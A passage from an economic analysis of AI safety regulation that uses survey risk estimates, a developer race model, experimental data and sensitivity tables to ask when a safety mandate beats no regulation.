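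Counting withdrawals also misses some harm, because a drug can injure many patients and stay on the market with a stronger warning. The figure of 56,000 life-years is therefore an upper limit only for the drugs that companies withdrew. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, which suggests that deadlines may affect the quality of a review as well as its speed. Sales are a doubtful measure of a drug's benefit, because insurers pay much of the price and patients often can't judge whether a drug works.

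Even so, Philipson and colleagues measured the gains and losses from speed in the same units and identified who receives them. They could do so because the FDA had approved many drugs and companies had withdrawn some of them, which left a record of both successes and failures.

### What we can say about AI

Developers of advanced AI have no comparable record of disasters, so estimates of the risk come mainly from surveys. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the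 median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38 per cent.

This disagreement is large enough to change the conclusion about a safety mandate. In the earlier comparison of a safe race with a faster one that might kill everyone, the safe race was better if the risk exceeded a threshold of 0.5 to 4.2 per cent, depending on the curvature of utility. The superforecasters' figure is below that range and the researchers' figure is above it.

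Both survey figures estimate the overall risk, given whatever precautions people take, whereas p is the risk from a developer that takes none. Suppose the overall risk is 5 per cent and a careful developer would still carry a risk of 1 per cent. The risk from a careless winner is then 9 per cent if the winner is equally likely to be careful or careless, and 41 per cent if only one winner in ten is careless. A survey would be more useful to an evaluator if it asked for the risk with and without specific safety work.

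Han and colleagues vary the speed advantage s instead of estimating it. A regulator could estimate it roughly from the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety work. If that share is x and progress is proportional to the remaining resources, skipping safety work makes a developer 1/(1 − x) times faster. The border between the innovation and dilemma zones in a short race, 1 − 1/s, then equals x.

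| Share of resources spent on safety | Speed advantage s | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.05 to 0.68 |
| 14.5% | 1.17 | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.78 |

The first two shares appeared in the earlier example of dividing a developer's computing power. With either share, a race would be in the dilemma zone at much lower risks than in the running example, which assumes that safety work takes a third of a developer's resources. Computing power is only part of what a developer gives up for safety. A developer that waits three months for test results loses time that its budget doesn't show, while safety research that also makes a product more useful sets the developer back less than the research budget suggests.

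Pauses in training could provide evidence about how much society loses from delay, but a company's own loss is a poor guide to this. Suppose two safe developers in the running example are level and one pauses for a month. It loses its half of the prize, 5,000 points, and its rival gains the same amount, so their combined payoff hardly changes. If both pause for a month, they stay level. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, together they lose about 25 points of the 10,000-point prize, plus whatever users lose by waiting. To measure society's loss from a real pause, the evaluator would need to know what rivals did during it.

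### Putting observed behaviour into the model

Laboratory experiments can replace the model's predictions about behaviour. Suppose that the share of developers in the running example who always skip safety work matches the share of unsafe choices in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han: 64 per cent at p = 0.1, and 56 per cent at p = 0.6 and 0.9. If developers meet at random, we calculate:

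| Disaster probability p | Welfare, predicted behaviour | Welfare, volunteers' behaviour | Gain from a safety mandate, predicted | Gain from a safety mandate, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.3 | 66.7 | −18.3 | −15.7 |
| 0.6 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 20.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 16.2 | 0 | 34.8 |

At the two lower risks, the volunteers' behaviour makes little difference to the conclusion. At a risk of 0.9, it changes the mandate from pointless to the most valuable in the table. The compliance zone exists only if developers respond to high risk as the model assumes.

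The 16.2 figure is probably too low. The volunteers were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, so safe developers would meet each other more often than they would at random. But even if safe developers raced only against each other, welfare at p = 0.9 would be 26.8, and a mandate would still add 24.2 points.

The volunteers were playing for points, so they may have taken risks that a company's board wouldn't. They also had little time to learn from others' disasters, unlike the developers in the evolutionary model. An evaluator who doubts the experiment can treat the volunteers' behaviour and the model's prediction as the two ends of a range.

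### Finding the inputs that change the ranking

A sensitivity check shows which of these uncertainties matter. The evaluator varies one input at a time over the range that the evidence allows, recalculates welfare under each regime, and notes where the ranking changes. Aghion and colleagues do most of this for the French rule:

| Input | Range | Loss of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the implicit tax | 0.5% to 4.6% | 1.0% to 10.5% |
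| How quickly research costs rise with more innovation (η) | 1.3 to 2 | 9.2% to 2.9% |
| Productivity gain from each innovation (γ) | 1.2 to 1.5 | 5.6% to 5.7% |
| Wages relative to output (ω) | 0.19 to 0.25 | 5.6% to 5.7% |

The results depend heavily on the size of the tax and the cost of research, but hardly at all on the other two inputs, so better data on wages would make little difference. The range for the tax covers only the middle half of the simulated values, so the full uncertainty is greater. Unlike the loss of innovation, the welfare loss also depends on how much weight people give to the future. It is 1.4 per cent of consumption if people value next year's well-being at 94 per cent of this year's, and 4.7 per cent if they value it at 98 per cent.

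The rule causes a loss in every row, but that doesn't settle whether France should keep it, because every row sets the benefit to employees at zero. The sensitivity check therefore doesn't show whether counting that benefit would change the result.

Our running example compares a safety mandate with no regulation. We start with p = 0.6, s = 1.5, free enforcement and no effects on outsiders. With these values, the mandate is ahead by 20.2 points per developer per round.

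| Input | Range | Basis for the range | The mandate stops being better when the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster probability p | 0.2 to 0.9 | assumed | below 0.34 or above 0.78 |
| Speed advantage s | 1.05 to 3 | assumed | above 2.5 |
| Share of developers that are unsafe without regulation | 56% to 100% | experiment and model | – |
| Outsiders' loss from a disaster, D | 0 to 770 | assumed | – |
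| Outsiders' gain from each step of progress, g | 0 to 153 | returns to ordinary research | above 40 |
| Cost of enforcement | 0 to 30 | assumed | above 20.2 |

The range for g assumes that outsiders gain up to three times the 51 points a safe developer earns per step, so society gains up to four times what the developer earns. This is a rough use of the ratio that Lucking and colleagues found, which applies to small additions to research. But the mandate falls behind when society gains about 1.8 times what developers do, which is less than either measured ratio. At p = 0.6, a regulator that ignored the value of research to others could therefore get the ranking wrong.

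The next table varies p and g together, because changing one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. It also shows what happens if a disaster wipes out the outsiders' gains along with the developer's.

| Mandate's lead in points | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gains to outsiders | −10.6 | 4.8 | 20.2 |
| g = 51, gains survive a disaster | −36.1 | −20.7 | −5.3 |
| g = 153, gains survive a disaster | −87.1 | −71.7 | −56.3 |
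| g = 51, a disaster destroys them | −20.8 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| g = 153, a disaster destroys them | −41.2 | 20.1 | 81.4 |

At p = 0.4 and 0.6, the ranking depends on whether the technology's benefits outlast a disaster. Larger benefits only widen the gap between the regimes. Knowledge that other firms have already learned would probably survive, but a service that people rely on might not. The result also depends on counting welfare per round. Both races take 100 steps of progress, so if the gains survive and we count welfare per race without discounting, the gains are the same under both regimes and the mandate ranks higher at all three risks.

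When many inputs are uncertain, the evaluator can draw all of them at random thousands of times and report how often each regime wins, as Jones did for safety spending. The result depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.775, g is drawn uniformly between 0 and 51, and the gains survive a disaster, the mandate wins in 35 per cent of cases. If the upper limit for g is raised to 153, the mandate wins in only 12 per cent, even though the evidence about the race is the same. The evaluator should therefore publish the values at which the ranking changes, so that readers who disagree with the ranges can see which regime wins under their own estimates.
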